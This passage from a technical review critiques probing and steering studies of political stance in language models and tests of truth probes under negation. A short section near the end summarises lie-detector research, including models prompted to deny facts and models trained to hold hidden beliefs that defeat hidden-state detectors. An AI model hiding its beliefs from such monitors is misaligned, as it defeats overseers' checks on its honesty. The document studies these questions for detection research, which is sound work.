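Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, argues that voting scores don't measure how partisans talk, which matters more for a system that generates text. Tam instead used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, and labeled each one with its author's party. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, at every layer, trained a logistic regression to predict the party from the hidden state of the last token.

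Tam measured success by the AUROC. It was 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, starting near chance, and 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. From layer 14 on it was above 0.92, with a maximum of 0.945. Tam chose layer 18 for the later experiments because the direction is stable there and a change made there can still affect the remaining layers. Projections onto the layer-18 direction also give an AUROC of 0.945, but this figure appears to include tweets from the probe's training data. On other tweets, the AUROC at layer 18 was 0.935.

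When Tam showed the model a single tweet and asked for the author's party, the model answered correctly only 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show, and that it uses this information implicitly in its framing, tone and choice of sources.

Part of the gap comes from comparing AUC with accuracy. Many tweets, such as holiday greetings, give no hint of party. If a third of the tweets were like this and the probe separated the rest perfectly, its AUC would be 0.944, but its accuracy would be only 83%. The remaining gap of about 19 percentage points may come from training. The probe was trained on more than 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. The probe can use any habit that differs between the parties, including habits that the model doesn't associate with either party.

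Some of these habits may belong to individual politicians. A typical member probably contributed hundreds of tweets, often with the same slogans, hashtags and place names. If the tweets were split at random, one member's tweets could appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe could identify members instead of parties. The paraphrased instructions in the self-correction study raise the same problem. The paper doesn't describe how the tweets were split.

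Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to examine what the direction contains. Five of the ten features with the largest weights at layer 18 respond almost only to one party's tweets. One Republican feature responds to criticism of the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy, and one Democratic feature responds to talk of voting rights, both of which are party talking points. Criticism of the administration also signals that a party is in opposition, so its link to a particular party can reverse after an election.

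### Why classifier weights and class means differ

Tam also calculated the difference between the average Republican hidden state and the average Democratic one. Used as a direction at layer 18, this difference reached an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the classifier. The gap shows that the difference of means isn't the best direction for classification. Tam takes it as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension in the model, but the classifier's weight vector is also a single direction, so one direction is enough to reach 0.945.

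A classifier can do better because it cancels noise. Suppose each hidden state has two entries. Let *s* be 1 for a Republican tweet and −1 for a Democratic one, and let *n* be something unrelated to party, such as the tweet's length, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The hidden state is

h = (*s* + *n*, *n*).

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives *s* + *n*. The noise is larger than the difference between the parties, and if it follows a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.71. The weights (1, −1) give

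(*s* + *n*) − *n* = *s*,

which separates the parties perfectly. The second entry has the same average in both parties, so on its own it contains no information about party. The classifier still gives it as much weight as the first entry, because subtracting it removes the noise.

The weights therefore show how to detect the concept, and not where in the hidden state the concept makes a difference. Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain-imaging data in 2014. Their remedy is the activation pattern, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the hidden states:

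a = Cov(h) w.

In the example, the first entry has a variance of 7.25, the second has a variance of 6.25, and their covariance is also 6.25. The pattern is (7.25 − 6.25, 6.25 − 6.25) = (1, 0), which points in the same direction as the difference of means.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam used, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes, which were unrelated to politics, predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a prompt that asks only for the answer would make the model answer correctly. Across 150 probes, the activation pattern and the difference of means were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

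The weights also depended more on the training data than the pattern or the difference of means did. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median cosine between these was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, but 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference of means. Tam reports more stable weights for the party probe, with cosines near or above 0.90 from layer 14 on, but stable weights can still point far from the difference between the parties.

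Noise cancelling is the most likely explanation for the gap between 0.945 and 0.715, though Tam doesn't report the cosine between the two directions or calculate an activation pattern. Even if this explanation is right, partisanship could also have several dimensions. A researcher could test for this by removing the classifier's direction, training a new probe on what is left, and checking whether the new probe can still identify the party.

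For a stance score, the difference matters most when researchers apply a direction to a new task, because noise that cancels in tweets may not cancel elsewhere. Suppose the new prompts raise the second entry by 3 and leave the first unchanged. The classifier's output *s* then drops by 3 for every text. The parties are only 2 apart, so even a Republican text now scores below the Democratic tweets in the training data. A projection onto the difference of means wouldn't change, but it would still contain the noise, so a researcher would need to average over many texts. If both directions give the same result on a new task, the result probably doesn't depend on cancellation.

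The same applies to steering along probe weights, as Kim and colleagues, Zhang, and Tam all do. In the example, adding (1, −1) changes the second entry as much as the first, although the second is unrelated to party. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions close to the difference of means usually steer better.

### Steering 150 prompts and removing the direction

Tam steered the model at layer 18 on 150 prompts, mostly the beginnings of sentences about disputed issues. The added vector was 15 to 30% as long as the hidden state. Given "Medicare for All would", the model promised comprehensive insurance for every American when steered left and called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. On the minimum wage, it described a favourable study from the Economic Policy Institute when steered left and an unfavourable one from the libertarian Cato Institute when steered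 right. The model often attributed invented statements to real politicians and commentators, usually from the side it was steered towards.

Steering also changed the answers to some prompts with no political content. When asked where in the US to move, the model steered to the left recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and the model steered to the right recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha and similar cities. Answers to questions about cars and home energy showed no clear political difference.

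Other examples don't fit the pattern. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. When steered left, it opposed adding justices to the Supreme Court, which mainly Democrats have proposed. When steered right, it called the idea a power grab by Trump, then argued that a court of 13 would be constitutional. Tam describes the effects as systematic but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts changed as expected or compare the results with those from random directions. Kim and colleagues' rated statements are therefore better evidence that steering changes political slant.

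Removing the direction gave mixed results. The sentence about Bernie Sanders became a neutral description of his office. The Medicare sentence became a conservative warning about patient care and doctors' autonomy, while the Obamacare sentence predicted a public health crisis after repeal. Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean. The model may have a general left lean spread throughout its weights. Partisanship may also occupy several directions, and the experiment removed only one, or later layers may rebuild the signal from other information.

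Removing the direction also may not make the hidden state neutral. Removal sets the projection to zero, but zero need not lie midway between the parties. If Republican tweets have an average projection of 5 and Democratic tweets 3, zero is well below the Democratic average, and removal would push every text to the left. Setting the projection to 4, the midpoint, would avoid this. The paper's examples also omit the model's unsteered continuations, so readers can't tell whether removal reduced the lean, increased it or left it unchanged.

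### From recognising a party to having a lean

Both directions come from texts in which the political position belongs to someone other than the model. Tam's probe was trained to identify who wrote a tweet, and Kim and colleagues' probes were trained to identify whose statement the model was about to generate. High accuracy on either task supports the content reading or the speaker reading. A higher score for a portrait of a Republican senator therefore doesn't show that the model has become more Republican.

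Steering appears to close the gap, because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But a direction can affect the output without measuring the output's usual slant. Suppose that slant, with positive values for conservative, depends on the projection *p* and on everything else in the model, *z*:

slant = 0.5*p* + *z*.

Model A has *p* = 0.2 and *z* = −1, so its slant is −0.9. Model B has *p* = −0.2 and *z* = 1, so its slant is +0.9. Raising *p* moves both models to the right by the same amount, so a steering experiment works equally well in both. But A's projection is to the right of B's, even though its text is to the left of B's. Steering validates the factor 0.5 but provides no information about *z*, which would include a general lean spread throughout the weights, as in Tam's first explanation.

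The score also depends on the role the prompt assigns. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) asked models to adopt liberal or conservative viewpoints and found that this changes how they represent the relations between common words. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets results like Kim and colleagues' as evidence that models infer which beliefs are plausible in a given context. On this account, a high score means that conservative text is likely to come next in that context. This tendency can change with the next prompt, so a researcher would have to show that it persists across prompts that give no hint of an expected viewpoint before calling it the model's own lean.

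Tam also claims that the model infers a user's party and adjusts its answers to match. None of the experiments tests this, because the people who wrote the tweets weren't users and Tam set the steering by hand. A direct test would give the model two conversations that end in the same question, one with a user who has revealed Republican views and one with a user who has revealed Democratic views. The claim would have support if the projections differed, the answers differed to match, and setting both projections to the same value made the answers alike. But this result would show that the model adapts to its users, which is close to the opposite of having a fixed lean of its own.

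## Four political directions in place of one left-right axis

Directions trained on legislators' votes or tweets follow a single left-right axis. Hu and colleagues replaced that axis with four directions, for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, and trained them on political statements. They claim that a learned vector can "detect the model's internal stance". Their paper first appeared in 2025, and the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 uses the phrase "internal political opinion". The experiments show that the models recognise the political leaning of a text in some detail, but they do not measure the models' own stance.

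### How one axis hides opposite views

People can be on the left on one question and on the right on another. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which is popularly described as far right but supports left-leaning economic policies.

Suppose we score economic and civil views separately, each from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The right favours free markets on economic questions and state authority on civil ones. A single axis that weights both equally gives the average of the two scores.

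| Views | Economic score | Civil score | Single-axis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free markets and personal liberty | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Redistribution and strong state authority | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Moderate on both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A libertarian and an authoritarian socialist disagree on both questions, but a single left-right axis gives them the same score as a moderate. Scoring each question separately distinguishes all three.

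Hu and colleagues call this problem a concept confound and found signs of it in the hidden states of Llama3-8B. At layer 20, right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with left-leaning statements about liberty. Both kinds of statement oppose state control, so the overlap isn't necessarily an error in the model. It is a problem only for a researcher who needs one direction to separate left from right.

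The confound may matter less for the models' own answers than for the texts they are given. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave seven open models the Political Compass Test, with 11 paraphrases of each statement, and found that larger models consistently gave more libertarian-left answers. Those answers are on the left of both scales in the table, so averaging the two scales wouldn't cancel them.

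### About 10,000 statements written by GPT-4o

The four dimensions come from 8 Values, an online political quiz. Each has a left and a right pole:

- economic: equality and market
- diplomatic: globe and nation
- civil: liberty and authority
- society: progress and tradition.

The researchers collected 970 news headlines from AllSides, a company that rates the political slant of US news outlets. They asked GPT-4o to comment on the headlines as a left-leaning or right-leaning assistant that supports a particular concept, such as wealth redistribution or a flat tax. This produced about 10,000 statements on 17 topics. For a headline about rising share prices and gloomy households, the left-leaning statement is that growth isn't reaching working people, and the right-leaning one is that high taxes and government intervention are to blame.

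The dimensions overlap in the materials, although Hu and colleagues treat them as non-overlapping. Regulation appears as both a left-leaning economic concept and a right-leaning civil one. One left-leaning statement in the society dimension, about Iowa removing gender identity from its civil rights code, appeals to civil liberties.

### Three ways to build a vector

The researchers tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they took the hidden state of each statement's last token and built vectors in three ways:

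- Mean difference: the average of the left-leaning statements minus the average of the right-leaning ones.
- Principal component: the direction along which the differences between paired left and right statements vary most.
- Logistic regression: the weights of a probe trained to predict the label, scaled to length one.

The table shows the percentage of held-out statements that each method classified correctly. Each figure is an average over the four dimensions, using the best layer for each.

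| Model | Mean difference | Principal component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 74.7 | 53.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 74.3 | 53.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.3 | 84.3 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-1B | 64.4 | 50.3 | 91.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 87.2 | 66.0 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.8 | 61.3 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5 | 83.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.5 | 54.4 | 95.0 |

Logistic regression did best in every model. Its accuracy was always highest on diplomatic statements (96 to 99%) and lowest on civil ones (85 to 92%). The principal component's accuracy was close to chance in four of the eight models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the method being unsupervised and cite a similar finding from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), who built the AxBench benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

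A more specific explanation is that the direction of greatest variation may differ from the direction that separates left from right. Suppose each hidden state has two entries, leaning and length. In half the pairs, the left statement's hidden state minus the right one's is (1, 3), and in the other half it is (1, −3). The mean difference is (1, 0), the leaning direction. Only the second entry varies across the differences, so their first principal component is (0, 1), the length direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the extreme case where every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference is then exactly that vector, but there is no principal component because nothing varies.

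A small change in the procedure can alter the result. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, includes a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members. If δ is a pair's difference and μ the average difference, the centred vectors are δ/2 and −δ/2. The method then finds the main direction of

¼ (Cov(δ) + μμᵀ),

whereas ordinary principal component analysis of the differences subtracts μ first and uses only Cov(δ). If the pairs differ by (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the midpoint version finds the leaning, and the ordinary version still finds the length. Hu and colleagues' description fits the version that uses differences, but they don't say whether they subtracted the average.

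The table may also understate how well the mean difference and the principal component separate the statements. For these two methods, the researchers classified each statement by the sign of its projection, while logistic regression also had a fitted bias. As with the toxicity scores, a vector common to all hidden states can shift every projection by the same amount. If the shift makes every projection positive, all statements are classified as left-leaning and accuracy is 50%, even when the direction separates the classes perfectly. This could explain why the mean difference scored 51.0% on diplomatic statements in Gemma-1B when logistic regression scored 96.3%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so reporting it would show how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

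The mean difference and logistic regression weights can give very similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their average cosine similarity across layers was 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion and 0.80 to 0.94 for honesty. Hu and colleagues don't report this comparison for their political vectors.

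### How separate the four directions are

Four directions provide four measurements only if they differ from one another. Hu and colleagues found that in Llama3-8B, their principal-component vectors for equality (economic left) and authority (civil right) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28.

If these correlations are cosines, they measure how much a shift along one dimension changes the score on another. At layer 8, a text that moves the hidden state one unit toward authority, without mentioning the economy, also moves the economic score 0.85 toward equality. At layer 28, the same text moves the economic score 0.17 toward the market. The researchers define the two poles of a dimension as opposite directions, so if equality matches authority, market also matches liberty. The layer-8 result is therefore the same confound as the overlap at layer 20.

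Training a separate vector for each dimension did not prevent the confound at layer 8. Hu and colleagues say their method disentangles the concepts in deeper layers, but they used the same method at layer 8 and at the deeper layer, so the improvement must come from what the model computes between the two.

The 0.85 correlation is also uncertain because it comes from principal components. If statement length or some other feature dominates the differences at layer 8, the vectors for two dimensions could be similar for reasons unrelated to politics. A principal component has no natural sign, since *v* and −*v* describe the same line. *EasySteer* fixes the sign by checking which class has the higher average projection. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they set the positive direction to mean left-leaning. If one sign were wrong at layer 8, the correlation would be −0.85 and the confound would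 disappear.

### Statements from outside the training data

For a harder test, Hu and colleagues used statements based on the 8 Values questionnaire and on Rate Your Bias, a self-assessment from AllSides. They report that in Llama3-8B, logistic regression probes each trained on one of the four dimensions remained highly accurate, while a probe trained on a single left-right axis got worse. The single-axis probe had done fairly well on the original data, so this difference is their main evidence that four directions are better than one. They show the accuracies in a colour chart and don't give the numbers in the text.

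The new statements are more like the training statements than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. A two-dimensional plot of 100 samples from each set at layer 16 shows that the hidden states of the new and training statements differ, but the researchers don't quantify the distance. The format also differs, because only the training statements are comments on news headlines. However, the 8 Values quiz also supplied the four dimensions and the concepts that GPT-4o had to support. One left-leaning test item calls for "progressive wealth taxes and targeted redistribution", and the training concepts include progressive tax and wealth redistribution. A stricter test would use parliamentary speeches or letters to newspapers, labelled by people who had not seen the quiz.

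The researchers ran the comparison in two ways. They tested each probe on new statements from its own dimension, and they also tested each probe on all the new statements together. High accuracy on the combined set would count against the idea of separate dimensions. If the four dimensions contribute equally, an economic probe that is perfect on economic statements and guesses on the rest would be right

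0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

of the time. A much higher figure would mean that the economic direction also identifies left and right on civil, diplomatic and social questions, as a single general axis would.

### What steering changed

When Hu and colleagues added a left-leaning economic vector at layer 15 of Llama3-8B, the hidden states of both left-leaning and right-leaning statements moved toward the original left-leaning group in later layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers. Steering at very early or late layers changed the hidden states either too much or hardly at all.

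For longer answers, they steered layers 15 to 25 of Mistral-7B and asked it how inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model summarised both sides. Steered left, it challenged the idea that inherited wealth is legitimate. Steered right at a strength of 1.5, it gave a muddled defence, and at 2 it replied "That's absolutely right!" and praised inheritance. At 2.5 it produced strings such as "fully support agree agree", so the usable range is narrow. Answers on some topics, such as healthcare, were hard to steer. The paper gives examples but no success rate or comparison with random directions.

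The inheritance example used a principal-component vector, and in Mistral-7B those vectors classified only 58.3% of economic statements correctly at the best layer. Either the vector tracks economic leaning well and zero was a poor threshold for classifying with it, or it hardly tracks leaning and still changed the answer. The steering may also have changed how readily the model agrees with a question's premise, since the right-leaning answer endorses the premise and the left-leaning one disputes it. Asking how inheritance is an *illegitimate* form of wealth would separate agreement from economic leaning.

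In another test, Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words Mistral-7B favoured at each layer when asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor has a positive or negative social impact. Without steering, it favoured "positive". With right-leaning steering, it favoured "negative" until the last two layers, where it favoured "subject", probably the start of "subjective". They conclude that a model's expressed opinions are not necessarily its internal intentions. But the "negative" that the last layers replaced came from the added steering vector, so the example shows that later layers can override an intervention, not that the model concealed an opinion of its own.

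### A statement's leaning and the model's own

In the detection experiments, the correct answer is always the leaning of the statement. The same unchanged model reads left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and the probe has to give them opposite scores. Let *y* be +1 for a left-leaning statement and −1 for a right-leaning one. The score is then roughly

score = *a* × *y* + *b* + noise.

Accuracy depends on how large *a* is compared with the noise. A fixed political stance would be the same for every statement, so it could appear only in *b*. Logistic regression adjusts its bias to cancel *b*, because a constant doesn't help it tell the classes apart. A score that measured only a fixed stance would classify half of the statements correctly, so an accuracy of 96% is evidence for the content reading.

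The probe could be detecting the model's agreement with each statement instead of the statement's leaning. A consistently left-leaning model would agree with the left-leaning statements and disagree with the right-leaning ones, so its agreement would match the labels. The detection prompt makes this less likely. Hu and colleagues added "The leaning is" after each statement and took the hidden state at the end of that phrase, where the next word should name the statement's leaning whether or not the model agrees with it. This phrase improved accuracy the most in a comparison of prompt wordings on outside economic statements.

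Ruling out that a probe tracks agreement would require a separate measurement of the model's opinion of each statement. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark of politicians' social media posts, prompts a model for a clear opinion of a post and uses a second model to classify that opinion as supporting or opposing the post. If a probe tracks agreement rather than content, its score should change when the model's opinion opposes a left-leaning post.

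Other studies suggest that knowing about political views differs from holding them. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, used probes to recover the opinions of 22 demographic groups. These groups disagree with one another, so a model can't hold every opinion that probes recover from it. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found no statistically significant relationship between models' ideology on questionnaires and their errors in classifying political bias.

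To measure the model's own stance, a researcher would need inputs that don't already express one. The researcher could ask "Should the government tax inheritance?" and take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures at this point for a different purpose. Left-leaning and right-leaning answers in the same format would provide a zero point for each of the four scores. The scores would then have to predict which side the model takes on new questions.

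Models known to differ in political leaning would provide a further check. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on economically left-leaning data and another on balanced data, then compared their answers with US opinion surveys. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning copy matched Democrats better than Republicans by 0.073, compared with 0.034 for the balanced copy. If Hu and colleagues' economic vector measures stance, the two copies should get different scores on the same neutral questions. The other three scores might shift too, because *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning on one political topic also changes a model's stance on others.

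Hu and colleagues report no vector scores on neutral questions. Their closest measurement is the unsteered model's preference for "positive" on the tax question, which they say fits earlier findings that language models lean left. They measured this preference from the model's vocabulary predictions for a single left-leaning proposal, without using any of the four political vectors.

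## Whether a direction follows a claim or its wording

A probe can classify political statements or toxic comments accurately by recognising their claims, their topics or just their vocabulary. Accuracy on similar texts doesn't show which of these it uses. Researchers can test this by negating a claim and checking whether its score reverses, or by applying the probe's direction to a dataset where the usual cues no longer match the label. Most evidence from these tests comes from probes for factual truth and the correctness of computer programs.

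### One claim and its negation

The sentences "The government should tax inheritance" and "The government should not tax inheritance" share a topic and almost all their words but make opposite claims. A direction that follows the claim should score one above a neutral text and the other below it, while a direction that follows topic or vocabulary should give them nearly the same score.

In practice, a direction may follow both the claim and its wording. Suppose a sentence scores 2.0 and its negation scores 1.0. Half their sum, 1.5, is the part that negation leaves unchanged, and half their difference, 0.5, is the part that negation reverses. The unchanged part may come from the wording or from a vector common to all hidden states. The reversed part is easier to interpret because subtracting the scores removes any constant they share.

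One pair isn't enough, because the direction might respond to the word "not" rather than to the claim. A second pair that starts from the other side of the issue distinguishes between the two explanations. The scores below are invented.

| Sentence | Direction follows the claim | Direction follows the topic | Direction follows "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should tax inheritance. | +1 | +1 | 0 |
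| The government should not tax inheritance. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The government should abolish inheritance tax. | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The government should not abolish inheritance tax. | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Adding "not" lowers the claim score in the first pair and raises it in the second. A direction that responds to the word "not" rather than to the claim gives the sentence with "not" a lower score in both pairs.

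The same test would work for the toxicity direction. If "You are an idiot" and "You are not an idiot" both score as highly toxic, the direction mainly follows vocabulary.

As with the political statements, a direction that passes may measure only which side a sentence takes, which supports the content reading. If it measured whether the model accepts the claim, the first sentence would score positive in a model that favours the tax and negative in one that opposes it.

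### Truth probes and the word "not"

Factual truth suits this test because researchers know the right answers and can choose statements that a model is very likely to judge correctly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes from an earlier study failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took this as a sign that the probes may detect something that merely correlates with truth in their training data.

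One study examined Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. It also used negated versions of the statements about cities and Spanish words. Negation exposes a likely confound, the probability of the text. In the largest model, the truth of city statements had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the model assigned to them, but the correlation was −0.63 for negated city statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that completion makes the statement false.

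To check whether truth probes detect only probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability are correlated, but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where the two conflict. Truth probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models. The number comparisons and the translations share neither a topic nor much vocabulary, so the truth probes must have learned something more general.

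In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was roughly opposite to the corresponding direction for negated statements about cities. The two directions then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so the city and country in a statement match exactly when *t* × *n* is 1. If the hidden state contains truth along a vector A and this association along a perpendicular vector C, then

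h = *t*A + *tn*C + everything else.

The difference between true and false statements is 2(A + C) for affirmative statements and 2(A − C) for negated ones. The cosine between these two directions is

(‖A‖² − ‖C‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖C‖²).

If C is twice as long as A, the cosine is −0.6, and a direction found from affirmative statements tends to classify negated ones backwards. If A and C are equally long, the cosine is 0, and the direction classifies negated statements at chance. If A is twice as long as C, the cosine is +0.6, and the direction transfers to negated statements. Successive layers of the 13-billion-parameter model showed these three cases in this order.

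In this model, training on both affirmative and negated statements helps because C cancels from the difference of class means when the set is balanced, leaving only A. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations.

A single direction may still leave out part of how a model represents truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) cites *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) for the finding that truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) lie in distinct subspaces. A researcher who keeps a second dimension for polarity can account for its effect so that it doesn't distort the truth score.

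*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. The researchers test this in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions. The proposal fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better in larger models. But the test counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so in the simple model above, a direction passes even if A is only slightly longer than C and almost half of the direction is association.

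Truth can also differ from what a model would normally claim. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers have the model play a character who denies the facts, then check whether probes still recover the default belief. This test separates the default belief from the position the model is currently expressing, but not from truth, because the researchers discard every question that the assistant answers wrongly.

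Scale helps with only some kinds of transfer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the models to lie. But every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

### A probe that learns without labels

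Sadiekh and colleagues extended the negation test from facts to harmful social claims. They used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. Unlike the toxicity and party probes, CCS uses no outside labels in training, so the study offers a way to test whether a direction follows a claim or its wording, rather than another example of measuring a model with a direction from a labelled dataset.

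CCS adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gives texts such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimises the average of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to one. The second pushes the smaller output toward zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 1 and 0 give the same zero loss as outputs of 0 and 1, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Sadiekh and colleagues averaged ten training runs but don't explain how they fixed the sign. If the sign differed between runs, the average would mix opposite scores.

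A probe could also reach zero loss by outputting 1 for every text with "Yes" added and 0 for every text with "No" added. Centring the hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" texts separately would remove this shortcut. The researchers centred the hidden states but don't say whether they did so separately.

One study applied CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". The training loss compares the "Yes" and "No" versions of each statement but never compares the safe statement with the harmful one, so checking whether the probe treats the statements in a pair as opposites is a real test.

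### Two measures of consistency

Let a₊ and a₋ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and let b₊ and b₋ be those for the harmful statement. Sadiekh and colleagues define two measures:

Polar consistency = ½[(a₊ − b₋)² + (a₋ − b₊)²] × sign(a₊ − b₊) × sign(b₋ − a₋)

Contradiction index = a₊b₊ + a₋b₋

If the probe treats the statements as opposites, "Yes" to one should score the same as "No" to the other, so the squared terms are close to their ideal value of zero. The two signs make polar consistency negative when the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts favour different statements. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

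The researchers also measured separation accuracy. They combined the two outputs for each statement into a score, ½(p₊ + 1 − p₋), and counted how often it was above 0.5 for safe statements and below 0.5 for harmful ones.

The following invented examples show how the two measures behave.

| What the probe does | a₊ | a₋ | b₊ | b₋ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
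| Accepts the safe statement | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Mostly recognises "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | +0.61 | 0.80 |
| Mostly recognises "Yes", with b₋ lower by 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.08 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| Is undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have identical values, so neither measure can distinguish a model that accepts safe claims from one that accepts harmful claims. Separation accuracy could distinguish them only if the researchers knew the sign of the direction. Polar consistency is also zero for an undecided probe, and a change of 0.04 in one output can move it from +0.61 to −0.64. The contradiction index does identify the probe that mostly recognises "Yes". Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on any one of the three measures.

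The tests covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. One dataset had 622 pairs that mixed negations with rephrased opposites, and another had 625 pairs built with "not". Separation accuracy reached 0.75 in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and lower contradiction than their base versions.

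In the larger models, the median contradiction index for layers with an accuracy of at least 0.75 was 0.410. This is closer to the 0.50 of an undecided probe than to the 0.18 of one that clearly accepts one statement. If the four outputs were symmetric, 0.410 would correspond to outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29. The probe often put the statements on the right sides but didn't separate them strongly.

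### Replacing "not" with a meaningless word

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and kept the original labels. For example, "Women are not suited for leadership roles" became "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" and was still labelled harmful. If the probe's success depends on the negation, this replacement should make the statements harder to separate.

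The results fit this prediction. In the larger models, the control changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. The differences between the two unaltered datasets were 0.030 and 0.073. The researchers also tried other replacements for "not", including "moo", "urm" and "432". Replacing "not" lowered accuracy wherever it had been at least 0.625.

The word "not" alone can't account for the original accuracy. The dataset balances it well, with "not" appearing in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. A classifier that labeled statements harmful if they contained "not" and safe otherwise would be right only 52.6% of the time.

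Words other than "not" may still help distinguish the two sentences in a pair, because many of the pairs aren't strict negations. The safe partner of "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is "Women excel in leadership roles", so the verb changes too. The hidden states of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to detect hate speech kept much the same pattern when "ttt" replaced "not", which suggests that the model relied on other words.

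The control also makes sentences ungrammatical, which alone could disturb the hidden states. Using an ordinary word such as "indeed" instead would be a sharper test. "Women are indeed suited for leadership roles" makes the opposite claim, so a direction that follows the claim should move it to the safe side. That shift would be stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy. The researchers also seem to have trained a new probe on each dataset. Training one probe on the rephrased pairs and applying it unchanged to the negated ones would test transfer more directly.

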